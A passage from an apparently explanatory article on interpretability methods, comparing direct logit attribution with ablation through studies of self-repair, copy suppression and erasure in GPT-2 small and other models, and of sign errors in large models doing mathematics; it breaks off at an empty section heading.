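To compare the directions, Trędowicz and colleagues restored or deleted the highest-scoring parts of 2,000 clips from each of two datasets. They measured how much more the model supported its label when those parts were restored than when they were deleted. For regions within frames, the averaged direction raised the difference from 0.396 to 0.433 on one dataset and from 0.348 to 0.364 on the other. It also helped choose whole frames on the first dataset, but not on the second. They tested only VideoMamba, so it is unknown how large the improvement would be in language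 models.

The 32–44% figure does not apply to a comparison of two words either. The length of the removed part is proportional to the logit for a single token, and to the logit difference for a comparison of two tokens, so it is zero when "Mary" and "John" have equal logits and largest when one logit is much higher than the other.

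## Removing the strongest head: why the score does not predict the loss

L9H9 has the highest direct score in GPT-2 small on Nanda's eight prompts, 2.99 out of an average logit difference of 3.55. If the score predicted the loss from removing the head, the difference would fall to 0.57. When Nanda removes L9H9 at the end of the TransformerLens notebook, the difference only falls to 2.92. (The notebook's text gives 2.99, which is the head's score, but the printed result is 2.92.) The actual loss is therefore 0.63, about a fifth of the score. A difference of 2.92 makes the right name about 19 times as likely as the wrong one, compared with less than twice as likely at 0.57.

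### Where the other 2.35 comes from

To target L9H9's direct effect, Nanda sets its output to zero only at the final "to" and lets all the later layers recompute. Recalculating every head's direct score in this altered run shows which heads' scores have changed.

| | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Original value | 3.55 |
| Score of L9H9 | −2.99 |
| L10H7 becomes less negative | about +1 |
| L10H10 becomes more positive | about +0.8 |
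| All other changes | about +0.6 |
| Value without L9H9 | 2.92 |

Without L9H9, the final normalisation divides by a slightly smaller number, but this explains very little of the gap. The ratio of the old scale to the new one ranges from 1.013 to 1.072 across the prompts and averages 1.042. Multiplying the predicted 0.57 by 1.042 gives 0.59. Even if we count the rescaling last, after the other heads have changed, it contributes only about 0.12 of the final 2.92. Most of the gap arises because later components write different outputs when L9H9 is missing.

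L10H7, the negative name mover, favoured the wrong name, "John", over "Mary" by about 1.9. Without L9H9, it does so by only about 0.9, and L10H10, one of the backup name movers, favours "Mary" more than before. Both changes help the right name, and researchers call both self-repair, but they have different causes.

### Heads that take over the copying

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads in 2022 while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They replaced the outputs of all three known name movers with averages from sentences with unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching into the logits with the name movers still disabled, and called the eight heads that now had the largest direct influence "backup name movers".

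These eight heads play several different roles in the intact model. Four behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, so most of what they write cancels in the logit difference. One copies the first "John", and the last seems to track the subjects of clauses and copies the second "John".

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused the backups. Dropout is a technique that randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, so a model trained this way has to keep working when parts of it are missing.

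In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how backup heads compensate when the name movers are removed. On their prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowered it to 2.29, while the combined direct score of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

To check that this rise mattered, they removed the name movers again but held the backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, only about half of the rise in the backups' scores, possibly because other heads adjusted in turn. Gong and colleagues also froze the eight heads that their own search method ranked highest, which lowered the logit difference by 0.90, so the original list of backups probably leaves out some heads that take part in the repair.

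Their search method removes each candidate head twice, once from the intact model and once from a model without the name movers, and ranks the heads by how much larger the effect is in the second case. They scored the method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Ranking heads by how much their direct scores changed when the name movers were removed scored higher, at 0.971, but requires knowing which two words to compare.

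Gong and colleagues also tried removing other sets of three heads, which damaged the model's output by a similar amount. Their method then ranked the backups slightly worse than chance, at 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general.

No method that examines one head at a time in the intact model can find every backup. Gong and colleagues prove this with a simple case. Suppose one head does nothing until a different head fails, and another never does anything. In the intact model, these two heads have the same output and the same effect when removed, so any score calculated from their outputs and removal effects must be the same for both. A head with a direct score near zero could therefore be either a backup or irrelevant to the task.

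### Copy suppression

L10H7 changes for a different reason. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what this head does on ordinary web text and found one main behaviour, which has three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text.
2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier appearance of that word.
3. It lowers that word's logit.

For example, given the prompt "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

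They checked steps 2 and 3 in the head's weights. For step 2, they calculated which earlier token the head would attend to if the stream pointed exactly along one token's unembedding vector, as though the model were predicting that token. In 95.72% of cases, the head would attend to that same token. For step 3, they calculated what L10H7 would write if it attended to one token alone. For 84.70% of GPT-2's vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. They then kept only the head's attention to strongly predicted words and the part of its output that lowers those words' logits, and removed everything else the head does. This preserved 76.9% of L10H7's effect on the model's predictions.

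In the sentence about the shops, L10H7 responds to the prediction of "Mary" that L9H6 and L9H9 write. Without L9H9, that prediction is weaker, so L10H7 attends to "Mary" less and lowers the "Mary" logit less.

This also explains why training would produce a head that favours the wrong name. Repeating an earlier word is often a mistake in ordinary text, so suppressing such predictions lowers the model's overall loss, even though it works against the right answer here. The suppression may also help with calibration, as Wang and colleagues suspected. Removing L10H7's direct effect turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues caution that the effect on calibration could be a side effect rather than the reason the head exists.

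When the name movers were removed, the negative heads L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39% of the self-repair in later heads, measured by the change in direct scores. Much of the rest came from backup heads. When the name movers raise "Mary", the negative heads attend more to the name and the backup heads attend less to it. Removing the name movers reverses both responses, so the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy the name more. Both changes raise the logit difference.

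McDougall and colleagues also tested which part of the name movers' output the later heads respond to. They took the change in that output caused by the removal, subtracted the part along Mary's unembedding vector, and passed the rest to the later heads. Most of the backups responded about as much as before, so they must respond mainly to the part perpendicular to that vector, which adds nothing to Mary's direct logit. L9H9 therefore affects later heads through a part of its output that its score for "Mary" doesn't measure.

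The negative heads can also compensate for each other. If L10H7 is removed, the prediction it would have lowered is still in the residual stream at L11H10, which then suppresses it more. The effect of removing L10H7 alone therefore understates how much it normally suppresses that prediction.

### A switch or a constant opposition

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the opposition is there all along and that removing a component only releases it, whereas the word "repair" suggests something that happens only after damage. They tested their claim on GPT-2 small by changing the name movers gradually instead of deleting them.

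They used 300 pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged. For each sentence, they replaced the outputs of L9H6 and L9H9 with a mixture of their outputs on that sentence and on its partner. A setting of 1 uses only the outputs on the sentence itself, −1 uses only those on its partner, and 0 is halfway between. At each setting, they measured how much each of ten circuit heads in layers 10 and 11 contributed to the right answer. A head's contribution would stay flat and then jump if it switched on only after serious damage, but would form a straight line if it always responded in proportion to the name movers.

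L10H7's response was a straight line with a slope of −0.886, so its contribution rose by about 0.89 logits between the intact model and the halfway point. Six other heads also had straight-line responses, and all of them opposed the name movers, but much more weakly, with the next steepest slope at −0.127. L11H10's response was curved at first because it reacts to the name movers largely through L10H7. It became a straight line when Ahmad and colleagues included L10H7 among the heads they controlled.

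They conclude that the backup behaviour Wang and colleagues reported also occurs because a constant opposition is released. The evidence for this is good for L10H7 but weaker for the backups. L10H10 added about 0.8 in Nanda's test, yet its slope here was only −0.0175. This may be because the two experiments remove different things. Setting L9H9 to zero removes all of its copying, while the halfway mixture still contains both names in equal amounts. If L10H10 responds to whether any name has been copied, it would react to the first change but barely to the second. Testing this would require deleting the name movers gradually rather than swapping the names.

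### Larger models and ordinary text

These results could be peculiar to GPT-2 small or to one kind of sentence. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues looked for self-repair in a model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. Their prompts asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They found self-repair there too and called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

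They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Then they added up how much the direct effects of all the later layers changed, and compared this total with the direct effect they had removed. They did this for every layer on 1,209 prompts, and measured the effects on the logit of the model's top answer.

When an attention layer in the middle of the model was removed, later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. The size of the removed effect predicted this response best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. For layers from 14 onwards, later layers made up for less than the full loss on average. The prediction was poor for early layers, which have almost no direct effect to replace, and for the last few, which have few layers after them that could respond.

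The source of the repair also depended on the depth of the removed layer. When an early attention layer was removed, most of the repair came from later attention layers increasing their contribution, as L10H10 does. When attention layer 23 was removed, almost all of the repair came from MLP layers that had been lowering the top answer's logit and now lowered it less, as L10H7 does.

This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation for self-repair. McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout. Dropout could still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2.

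Rushing and Nanda moved from whole layers to single heads in 2024, and from selected facts to general text. They studied models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, replacing a head's output with its output on unrelated text. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The same formula applied to the logit difference gives a self-repair of 2.36 for L9H9.

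They found self-repair of later heads in every family, but it was partial and noisy. There was almost none on some tokens, while on others it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. In Pythia-410M, L20H14 had sizeable direct effects on many tokens, but these showed no clear relationship with the loss from removing it.

Some of this noise may come from replacing a head's output with its average. Ahmad and colleagues calculated where that average falls on their scale from 1 to −1 for name movers. It was typically close to 0, as one would hope, but it fell outside the scale in 40% of sentence pairs for L9H6 and 8% for L9H9. The same procedure can therefore be a mild change for one prompt and an extreme one for another.

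Rushing and Nanda also measured the final normalisation's contribution, at about 30%. They loosely describe this as a share of self-repair, but they calculated it as a share of the removed head's direct effect, with each token's result limited to between 0 and 100%. They treat the figure as a sign that the normalisation's contribution is real rather than as a precise estimate.

In Nanda's test with L9H9, by contrast, rescaling explains at most about 5% of the repair. The choice of measure probably explains much of the difference, since rescaling usually changes a single logit more than it changes the gap between two plausible answers. Ahmad and colleagues also measured a gap, between "true" and "false", and found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

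In those four models, one or two neurons were responsible for just over half of the model's judgement of whether a statement was true. Ahmad and colleagues changed these neurons gradually and examined 81 later units that the change could reach. Of these, 68 responded roughly linearly, with 52 opposing the neurons and 16 reinforcing them. They had chosen units whose weights raise or lower the scores of words related to truth, so the proportions don't apply to the models as a whole.

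The repair can also depend on very few neurons. Rushing and Nanda removed an earlier head from Llama-7B and examined the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer, using the tokens on which that head had its largest direct effects. In over 40% of these cases, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the loss. Often such neurons had been opposing the head's effect, and their opposition weakened once the head was removed. The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt, so they are hard to account for in advance.

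Components often oppose each other even when none are removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven open model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer just wrote. This pattern does not appear in GPT-2, so it can't explain L10H7.

It is still unclear why models compensate for a deleted head, since nobody deletes heads in normal use. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers perform similar steps, each reducing the remaining error in the prediction. If one head doesn't copy the name, the resulting error would remain in the stream, and a later head would respond to it.

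L10H10 may be a later name mover that usually has nothing left to do. Two findings support this view for the Mary-and-John task. The backup heads copy names in ordinary text even when no heads are removed, and they start copying names when they receive the stream that the name movers normally read. But Rushing and Nanda note, from informal observation, that other heads don't seem to compensate for removing previous token heads or induction heads, so this view can't cover every kind of head.

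### Which number measures importance

L9H9 has a score of 2.99, but removing it lowers the logit difference by 0.63. Nanda treats the score as the better guide to the head's importance, writing that simple removal "will significantly underestimate the importance of the name movers". On this reading, L9H9 contributes most of the logit difference, and the small drop shows only that other heads can compensate when it is removed.

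McGrath and colleagues give a reason to doubt the score instead. If later components are certain to undo part of what a head writes, the head's direct effect overstates its contribution to the final answer. On this reading, the score of 2.99 is too high.

Two invented models show when each reading is correct. In both, head A has a score of 3, and removing it lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2.

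| | Model with a backup | Model with an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Head A writes | 3 | 3 |
| Head B writes | 0 | −2 |
| Other components write | 0 | 2 |
| Logit difference | 3 | 3 |
| Head B writes when A is gone | 2 | 0 |
| Logit difference without A | 2 | 2 |

In the first model, head A supplies the whole difference and B contributes only after A is gone, so the loss of 1 is smaller than A's normal contribution. In the second model, B always cancels 2 of the 3 that A writes, so the score of 3 is larger than A's net contribution. Head A's score and the loss from removing it are the same in both models. To tell the models apart, we have to look at B's score before and after the removal.

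L9H9 is a mixture of the two cases. In the intact model, L10H7 cancels about 1 of L9H9's score of 2.99, which leaves a net contribution of about 2. L10H10 adds its extra 0.8 only when L9H9 is missing. As measures of L9H9's net contribution, the score is therefore too high and the loss of 0.63 is too low. This division is rough because it leaves out the remaining 0.6 of the repair, which comes from many small changes.

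The score measures how much L9H9 wrote towards "Mary" rather than "John" on these prompts, regardless of what other heads would have done in its absence. The loss shows how the model would behave without L9H9. Someone who wants to stop the model from answering "Mary" therefore needs the loss, which shows that deleting the highest-scoring head achieves very little. The 0.63 would mislead anyone trying to find out which heads produced the answer.

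Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect is irrelevant if the rest of the model compensates perfectly for its removal, or important but replaceable. Both descriptions can be true of the same head, because it can help produce the model's answer even if the model would give the same answer without it.

Removing heads one group at a time can also make every group look unnecessary. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and the eight backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the total from removing each group separately. Neither the direct scores nor the separate removals would have predicted this.

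Self-repair is often less of a problem for finding circuits than these numbers suggest. Rushing and Nanda point out that a researcher usually only has to decide whether a head belongs in the circuit, and that a few heads tend to matter far more than the rest. A head that matters ten times as much as most others will still stand out if the model repairs half of its effect. Errors are more likely among heads of middling importance, because the amount of repair differs from head to head. They are also more likely on narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete.

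## A four-layer model that erases its own writing: scores without an effect

Later heads in GPT-2 small offset part of what L9H9 writes, but most of its push towards "Mary" still reaches the logits. Later layers can erase almost all of an earlier head's output. Direct logit attribution still gives that head a score, because it uses the vector the head wrote, not what remains of it at the end.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes such a head in GELU-4L, a small model that Neel Nanda trained on web text and Python code. The model has four layers with eight heads each, and its residual stream is a vector of 512 numbers.

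### Erasure and the projection ratio

Elhage and colleagues had suggested in 2021 that models might clear out old information. A transformer's heads and neurons compute far more numbers than the residual stream has room for, so space in the stream should be scarce. Some components might free it by removing vectors that later layers no longer need. Janiak and colleagues call this erasure and define it in three steps:

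1. A component writes a vector to the stream.
2. Later components read the vector and use it.
3. Another component reads the vector and writes its negative, which cancels it.

An erasing head cancels a vector whether or not that vector is related to the next word. In copy suppression, by contrast, L10H7 lowers the logit of a word the model is about to repeat.

To measure how much of a vector b is present in another vector a, they use the projection ratio:

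PR(a, b) = (a · b) / (b · b)

Here b is the output of the writing head, and a is either the stream at some later point or the output of another component. A ratio of 1 means a contains all of b, 0 means it contains none, and −1 means it contains the exact opposite of b. The ratio can't show where that part of a came from, since other components may write in the same direction.

They calculated the ratio for every component on 300 samples of the model's training text. The clearest case was L0H2, a head in the first layer. The ratio was about 1 after L0H2 wrote its output, stayed there through the next layer, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of those eight heads, L2H2 to L2H7, wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2. Their combined output had a median ratio of −0.907, so they typically removed about 91% of L0H2's output. In a quarter of cases the ratio was below −1.128,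 meaning they removed more than L0H2 had written.

The six heads could produce these ratios without responding to L0H2, if they write a fixed vector that happens to point the other way. Janiak and colleagues therefore subtracted L0H2's output from the values that these heads read, and left it in place for everything else, including the heads' attention patterns. With this link cut, 0.91 of the vector was still in the stream after the attention heads of layer 2, compared with 0.12 in a normal run. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in that layer depends on the link. The ratio then fell somewhat in the later layers, which may also do some erasing.

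The purpose of L0H2's output is less clear. In the paper's first version, Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023) note that L0H2 resembles heads that record a token's position in the text, and that the amount of erasure seems to vary more with position than with the prompt. They didn't identify which components use the vector before it disappears, so the second step of the definition is still an assumption for this head.

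### Two large scores that mostly cancel

If the erasing heads wrote exactly −b, their combined score would cancel L0H2's, whichever two words we compared. A ranking could still put L0H2 among the strongest supporters of the right word and its erasers among the strongest opponents.

Janiak and colleagues tested this on 30 samples of text, comparing the model's top two predictions at every position, which gave about 30,000 comparisons. The erasing heads also do other work, so they isolated the part of the heads' output that depends on L0H2. They ran the model normally, ran it again with L0H2's output removed from what these heads read, and subtracted one result from the other. The score of this part correlated with L0H2's own score at −0.70, and the fitted line had a slope of −0.61, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. In the first version, using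 the heads' whole output gave a correlation of only −0.16, so someone who compared only those scores with L0H2's could easily have missed the connection.

The heads remove 91% of the vector but only 61% of the score. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a head writes (2, 1), its erasers write (−1.7, −1.1), S is 1, and the direction u_correct − u_alternative is (1, −1).

| | Vector | Projection ratio | Score |
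|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Erasers | (−1.7, −1.1) | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| What remains | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The erasers remove 90% of the vector but also write a small component at right angles to it. That component changes the logit difference but not the projection ratio. With a different pair of words, the same erasers could remove more or less of the score.

### "Either on the top or on the"

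L0H2's output happens to line up with the unembedding vectors of a few tokens, including "bottom". Janiak and colleagues searched for such tokens and then wrote prompts that each token would naturally complete. One prompt is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". GELU-4L ranks "bottom" first and "top" second, with a logit difference of 1.07. L0H2 has a sizeable score in favour of "bottom".

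If a head helps with this choice, its score should depend on the sentence, which has already mentioned the top. The researchers replaced L0H2's input with 300 unrelated texts of the same length, and its score for "bottom" over "top" hardly changed. The same happened with three other prompts, including one where the model prefers "State" to "University" after "I went to university at Michigan". When they ran the same test on each prompt's highest-scoring head, its score changed sharply.

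Their conclusion that L0H2 does not directly contribute to these predictions is a little too strong, because its vector does add something to the logit difference before the erasers remove most of it. But L0H2 can't explain why the model predicts "bottom" here, since it would favour "bottom" just as strongly if the right answer were "top". In this respect it is like the constant in GPT-2 small's final LayerNorm, which favours "John" over "Mary" in every sentence.

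The prompts were adversarial because the researchers picked tokens on which L0H2 would score highly. The four examples show that such false scores can occur, but not how often.

### What swapping the answers cancels

Janiak and colleagues recommend testing a score on varied prompts, especially ones with different right answers, and adding activation patching. The cupboard prompt pairs naturally with "either on the bottom or on the", where "top" is right. L0H2's constant push towards "bottom" helps the right answer in one prompt and hurts it in the other, so its average score is about zero. A bias towards one name averages out in the same way in Nanda's paired prompts. The two prompts should be the same length because L0H2's output seems to depend on position.

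Swapping can't remove every false score, though. Suppose an early head adds 1 in favour of the right word in both versions, and a later head subtracts 1 in both. Their averages are 1 and −1, although together they contribute nothing. Activation patching can reveal this. If we copy the early head's output from the partner prompt and recompute the later head, both contributions change sign and the logit difference stays the same. It would change only if some other component also used the early head's output.

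Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model, and say more research is needed to learn how far the result extends. Researchers have found evidence of similar offsetting in larger models. In the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, for example, some MLP layers lower the top answer's logit. But few studies have traced a particular vector from the component that writes it to the components that erase it.

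### How much of a logit cancels

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured total cancelling in 18 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Six were trained for the study and twelve came from other developers. The components were single MLP neurons and single attention channels, which are smaller than the components in most of the work so far. An attention channel is one of the numbers (64 per head in GPT-2 small) that a head multiplies by its output weights. Oskin scored each component by what it adds to the logit of the model's top prediction, relative to the vocabulary's average rather than to a particular wrong word.

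Across the 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net total. In the main model, a newly trained one with GPT-2 small's architecture, the ratio was twenty, with about 21 logits in favour and 20 against for every logit of net support. These totals don't establish erasure, because two components' contributions can cancel without either component responding to the other.

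So much cancelling makes it hard to say how many components are responsible for a prediction. A common approach is to rank them and count how many it takes to reach 90% of the total, but there are three possible totals. Suppose one component adds 5 to a logit, another adds 4, forty add 0.5 each, and thirty-eight subtract 0.5 each. The last column gives Oskin's median results for the main model, which has 46,080 components.

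| 90% of what | Total in the example | Components needed, out of 80 | Components needed in the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net sum | 10 | 2 | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 29 | 37 | 11,974 |
| All contributions, ignoring signs | 48 | 71 | 23,971 |

Oskin argues for the net sum, because the other two totals count contributions as part of the answer even when they cancel out. By the net sum, 53 components account for 90% of a typical prediction. But if the model writes 21 logits in favour for each logit of net support, those 53 supply only about 4% of the logits in favour, so the 90% figure depends on treating nearly everything else as background.

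Oskin tested that assumption with pairs of passages that end in the same four tokens but lead the model to different confident predictions. The word that wins in one passage is then a plausible wrong answer in the other. If the model had a mechanism for suppressing the wrong word, that word should receive unusually strong negative contributions. But in six models, the ratio of negative to positive contributions was nearly the same for the losing word as for another word that was merely a candidate. The losing word's net total was still positive in at least 95% of pairs, and it usually lost because the winner received more support, not because anything pushed it down. GPT-2 small was one of the six models, so these totals evidently don't reveal a suppressing head such as L10H7. However, the pairs were not chosen for repeated words, where that head matters most.

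The net sum can also mislead. In one training run of the main model, four attention channels wrote large, almost constant vectors at every position. These vectors dominated the sum, so one or two components seemed to account for the whole prediction. After Oskin subtracted each component's average output, that number rose to 94. Like L0H2, these channels had scores that did not reflect the text. Constant outputs supplied about three quarters of the positive and negative contributions in the main model, half in GPT-2 small and a quarter in two newer models, Gemma-3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. In a comparison of two words, swapping which one is right would cancel the constant part.

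Dividing by a small net sum is riskier when a method does it repeatedly. Chen and colleagues trace credit backwards through the layers and divide it among the contributors at each step. If two components contribute 10 and −9, the net is 1 and the first gets ten times the credit being divided. Three such steps would multiply the credit by a thousand. To prevent this, they never let the denominator fall below 80% of the sum of the absolute values. Here that minimum is 15.2, so the first component's share is 0.66 instead of 10. Oskin's count of 53 uses a single division, so the error can't build up across steps.

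### Carrying, needing and sufficing

Oskin also deleted components to find out how many a prediction needs and how few are enough. These are the medians for the main model:

| Question | Components | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Which carry 90% of the net sum? | 53 | Add up the scores, starting with the highest |
| Which can't the prediction lose? | 13 | Delete from the top of the ranking until the predicted token changes |
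| Which are enough to produce it? | 8 | Keep only these at the last position and set the rest there to zero |

The 13 components are necessary as a group, but the figure covers only the 73% of predictions that changed at some point as Oskin deleted components down the list. The other 27% never changed. Deleting the same number of random components rarely changed the prediction. Sometimes deleting more components brought the original prediction back, another sign that the remaining components react to the deletions.

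The eight sufficient components are not the eight with the highest scores, which reproduced the prediction only 7% of the time when kept. Oskin had to search for a sufficient set by restoring components that supplied input to the ones already kept, then removing any that were unnecessary. The full model still processed the earlier positions, so the eight components could use everything it computed there. Other sets can also be sufficient. When Oskin ran the search from two different starting points, a fifth of the resulting pairs of sets had no component in common. In the twelve models from other developers, the median size of a sufficient set ranged from 2 to 16.

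Finally, Oskin compared the scores directly with the effect of deleting components. If the scores matched this effect exactly, deleting a group of components would lower the predicted token's logit by the sum of their scores.

| Highest-scoring components deleted | Actual drop as a share of the summed scores |
|---|---|
| 4 | 42% |
| 16 | 50% |
| 64 | 47% |

About half of the expected loss didn't happen. Oskin attributes this to self-repair, and cites the work on GELU-4L as another reason to expect scores to overstate the effect of deletion. The scores were still informative about single components, since a component's share of the support for a token correlated at 0.60 with the loss from deleting it. They were less reliable for comparing layers. The later half of the main model had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half, but deleting its top 16 components changed 32% of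 predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half.

These drops are in a single logit, which also moves when deletion changes the scale of the final normalisation. Oskin therefore prefers to measure damage by the logit difference between the predicted token and its strongest competitor. The two measures differed on whether a deletion had helped or hurt in 39% of cases in the original GPT-2 small, but typically in only 3% in the main model.

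## Plus or minus: sign errors in models of up to 72 billion parameters

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied direct logit attribution to the largest Chinchilla model (70 billion parameters) as it answered multiple-choice questions with a letter. They compared the correct letter's logit with the average for A, B, C and D. Of the model's 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the positive contributions. When the researchers copied those 45 outputs from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer. The most important heads attended to the correct letter and raised its logit. But a component's direct effect was only a rough guide to its total effect; the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Head L24H18 added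 little to the logits but had a large total effect, because it carries information about the correct option to the heads that pick the letter.

Later work suggests that a model can settle on an option well before it picks the letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers on the residual streams of two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The classifiers could identify the winning option as soon as the model had read the last option, but could identify its letter only near the answer. But copying the early signal between prompts hardly changed the answer, so the models may not use it in that form. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes heads that choose an option by attending to its content, and finds them more like L24H18 than like the letter heads.

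A plus or minus sign has only one alternative, so researchers don't have to choose what to compare the correct sign with, as they do with four letters. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) compared the two signs to study sign errors in mathematics. They tested whether finding the layers that write a wrong sign shows how to change it.

### One wrong sign

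In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B had to calculate the determinant of a 4×4 matrix. The usual method multiplies each entry in the first row by the determinant of a smaller matrix, then combines the four products with alternating signs: plus, minus, plus, minus. Qwen's only error was writing a minus instead of a plus before the third product, which was −120. As a result, it calculated 345 − 160 + 120 + 18 = 323 instead of 345 − 160 − 120 + 18 = 83.

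The second task was integration by parts, a rule in calculus that replaces one integral with another:

∫u dv = uv − ∫v du

Each use of the rule introduces a new minus sign, which is easy to lose or misapply when one step sits inside another.

Besides Qwen, Agarwal and colleagues studied Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B and Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. They collected 1,528 solutions with a sign error and 1,725 correct ones, for a total of 3,253. They used 1,000 of these to choose which layers to test and held out the other 2,253 for the tests. Some stronger models rarely make this mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no sign errors in the benchmark that supplied the first determinant problems.

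For each case, the researchers gave the model its own solution again, up to the token just before the sign, and measured

lead = logit(sign the model wrote) − logit(other sign)

For a correct solution, this score is the usual logit difference. When the model makes a sign error, the written sign is wrong, so a component with a positive score raises the logit of the wrong sign relative to the right one.

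### When the sign becomes visible

Agarwal and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer and recorded where the lead was largest. For 70% to 100% of errors, depending on the model and task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers. It mostly peaked just as late in correct solutions, except for Gemma's determinants, where only 36% did so. On 48 plain subtraction problems, the lead peaked in the last quarter every time for the four models other than Gemma. A late peak is therefore a general feature of how these models write signs and isn't specific to their mistakes.

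The 70% to 100% range covers only cases where the written sign finished at least 2 logits ahead, which leaves out about a third of the determinant errors. Counting all held-out determinant errors lowers the late share from 95% to 52% for Mistral and from 80% to 61% for Qwen.

Some of the excluded cases are unexplained. The models always chose their highest-scoring token, so the sign they wrote should also be ahead when they process the same text again. It was ahead in only 66 of Gemma's 126 held-out determinant errors. This makes the lead a less reliable measure for some models than for others.

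A large early lead can also be misleading. In the Qwen example, minus leads by 4.82 before the first layer runs, because the embedding of the last token before the sign, "})", happens to point towards minus. The lead then turns negative and becomes positive for good only in the last 5% of the layers. Agarwal and colleagues checked all such cases and found that the sign was settled early in only 26 of the 703 determinant errors with a clear final lead.

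They argue that if a model made the mistake earlier and carried it forward, the wrong sign would be visible in the middle layers. But the logit lens would show the mistake there only if the model stored it at the last position, in the direction that separates the two signs. In GPT-2 small, heads detect the repeated "John" several layers before the final position shows any preference for "Mary". These models' representation of which term they had reached could similarly have gone wrong long before they wrote the sign. The late peak shows when the preference reaches the output, which may be later than the step that went wrong.

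### Layers that always push minus and layers that amplify

In direct logit attribution, a few late MLP layers account for most of one sign's lead over the other. These layers contribute to both correct solutions and errors. Unlike in the Mary-and-John task, copying from the prompt isn't enough here, because the right sign depends on where the term comes in the formula.

A layer with a positive average score could be pushing towards minus every time, which looks like support for the written sign whenever that sign is minus, or it could be strengthening whichever sign the model is about to write. Agarwal and colleagues call the first kind of layer a stamp and the second an amplifier, and distinguish them by scoring the plus and minus cases separately.

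Suppose a layer adds f to the lead of the written sign, whichever it is, and also pushes towards minus by m every time. It then scores f + m when the model writes minus and f − m when it writes plus, so f and m can be separated in the same way as GPT-2 small's skill and its bias towards particular names. The split is rougher here because the plus and minus cases come from different problems. These are the results for one layer per model, on determinant errors:

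| Layer | Score when writing minus | Score when writing plus | f (follows the written sign) | m (always towards minus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen L75 | 1.74 | −0.72 | 0.51 | 1.23 |
| Gemma L58 | 2.18 | −0.98 | 0.60 | 1.58 |
| Llama L79 | 1.13 | 2.99 | 2.06 | −0.93 |
| Phi L39 | 0.97 | 1.56 | 1.27 | −0.30 |
| Mistral L39 | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Qwen's L75 and L78 push towards minus even when the model writes plus. They do this on correct solutions too, where L75 scores −1.02 when the model correctly writes plus. Llama's L79 supports both signs. Gemma's L58 behaves differently depending on the cases. On correct determinant solutions it has positive scores for both signs, so it acts more like an amplifier there.

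A layer can score positive for both signs by amplifying an earlier choice or by working out the sign itself. In the second case, the score is positive because the layer's output helps determine which sign the model writes. For Llama, the successive logit lens readings support amplification, because the written sign is usually ahead before the last three layers increase its lead.

Qwen can still write plus because L77, which comes between the two layers that push towards minus, pushes towards plus. Its push is strongest when the model writes plus. Agarwal and colleagues call L77 a rescue layer and suggest that Qwen makes errors when nothing opposes its tendency to write minus. This can explain at most half of its determinant errors, because Qwen wrote a wrong minus in 102 of them and a wrong plus in 104. When the error is a wrong plus, a push towards plus makes it worse.

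The habit of writing minus seems to come at least partly from pretraining. In the base version of Qwen, before instruction training, L78 already pushed towards minus in both groups, with scores of 3.44 for minus and −1.23 for plus. On the same texts, the finished model's scores were 4.82 and −1.99. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that written mathematics marks negative results with a sign ("−67") but usually leaves positive ones unmarked ("67"), so models learn to predict a minus. They haven't checked this against training data. They found no fixed push towards plus in any layer they tested.

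### Reversing a layer's push

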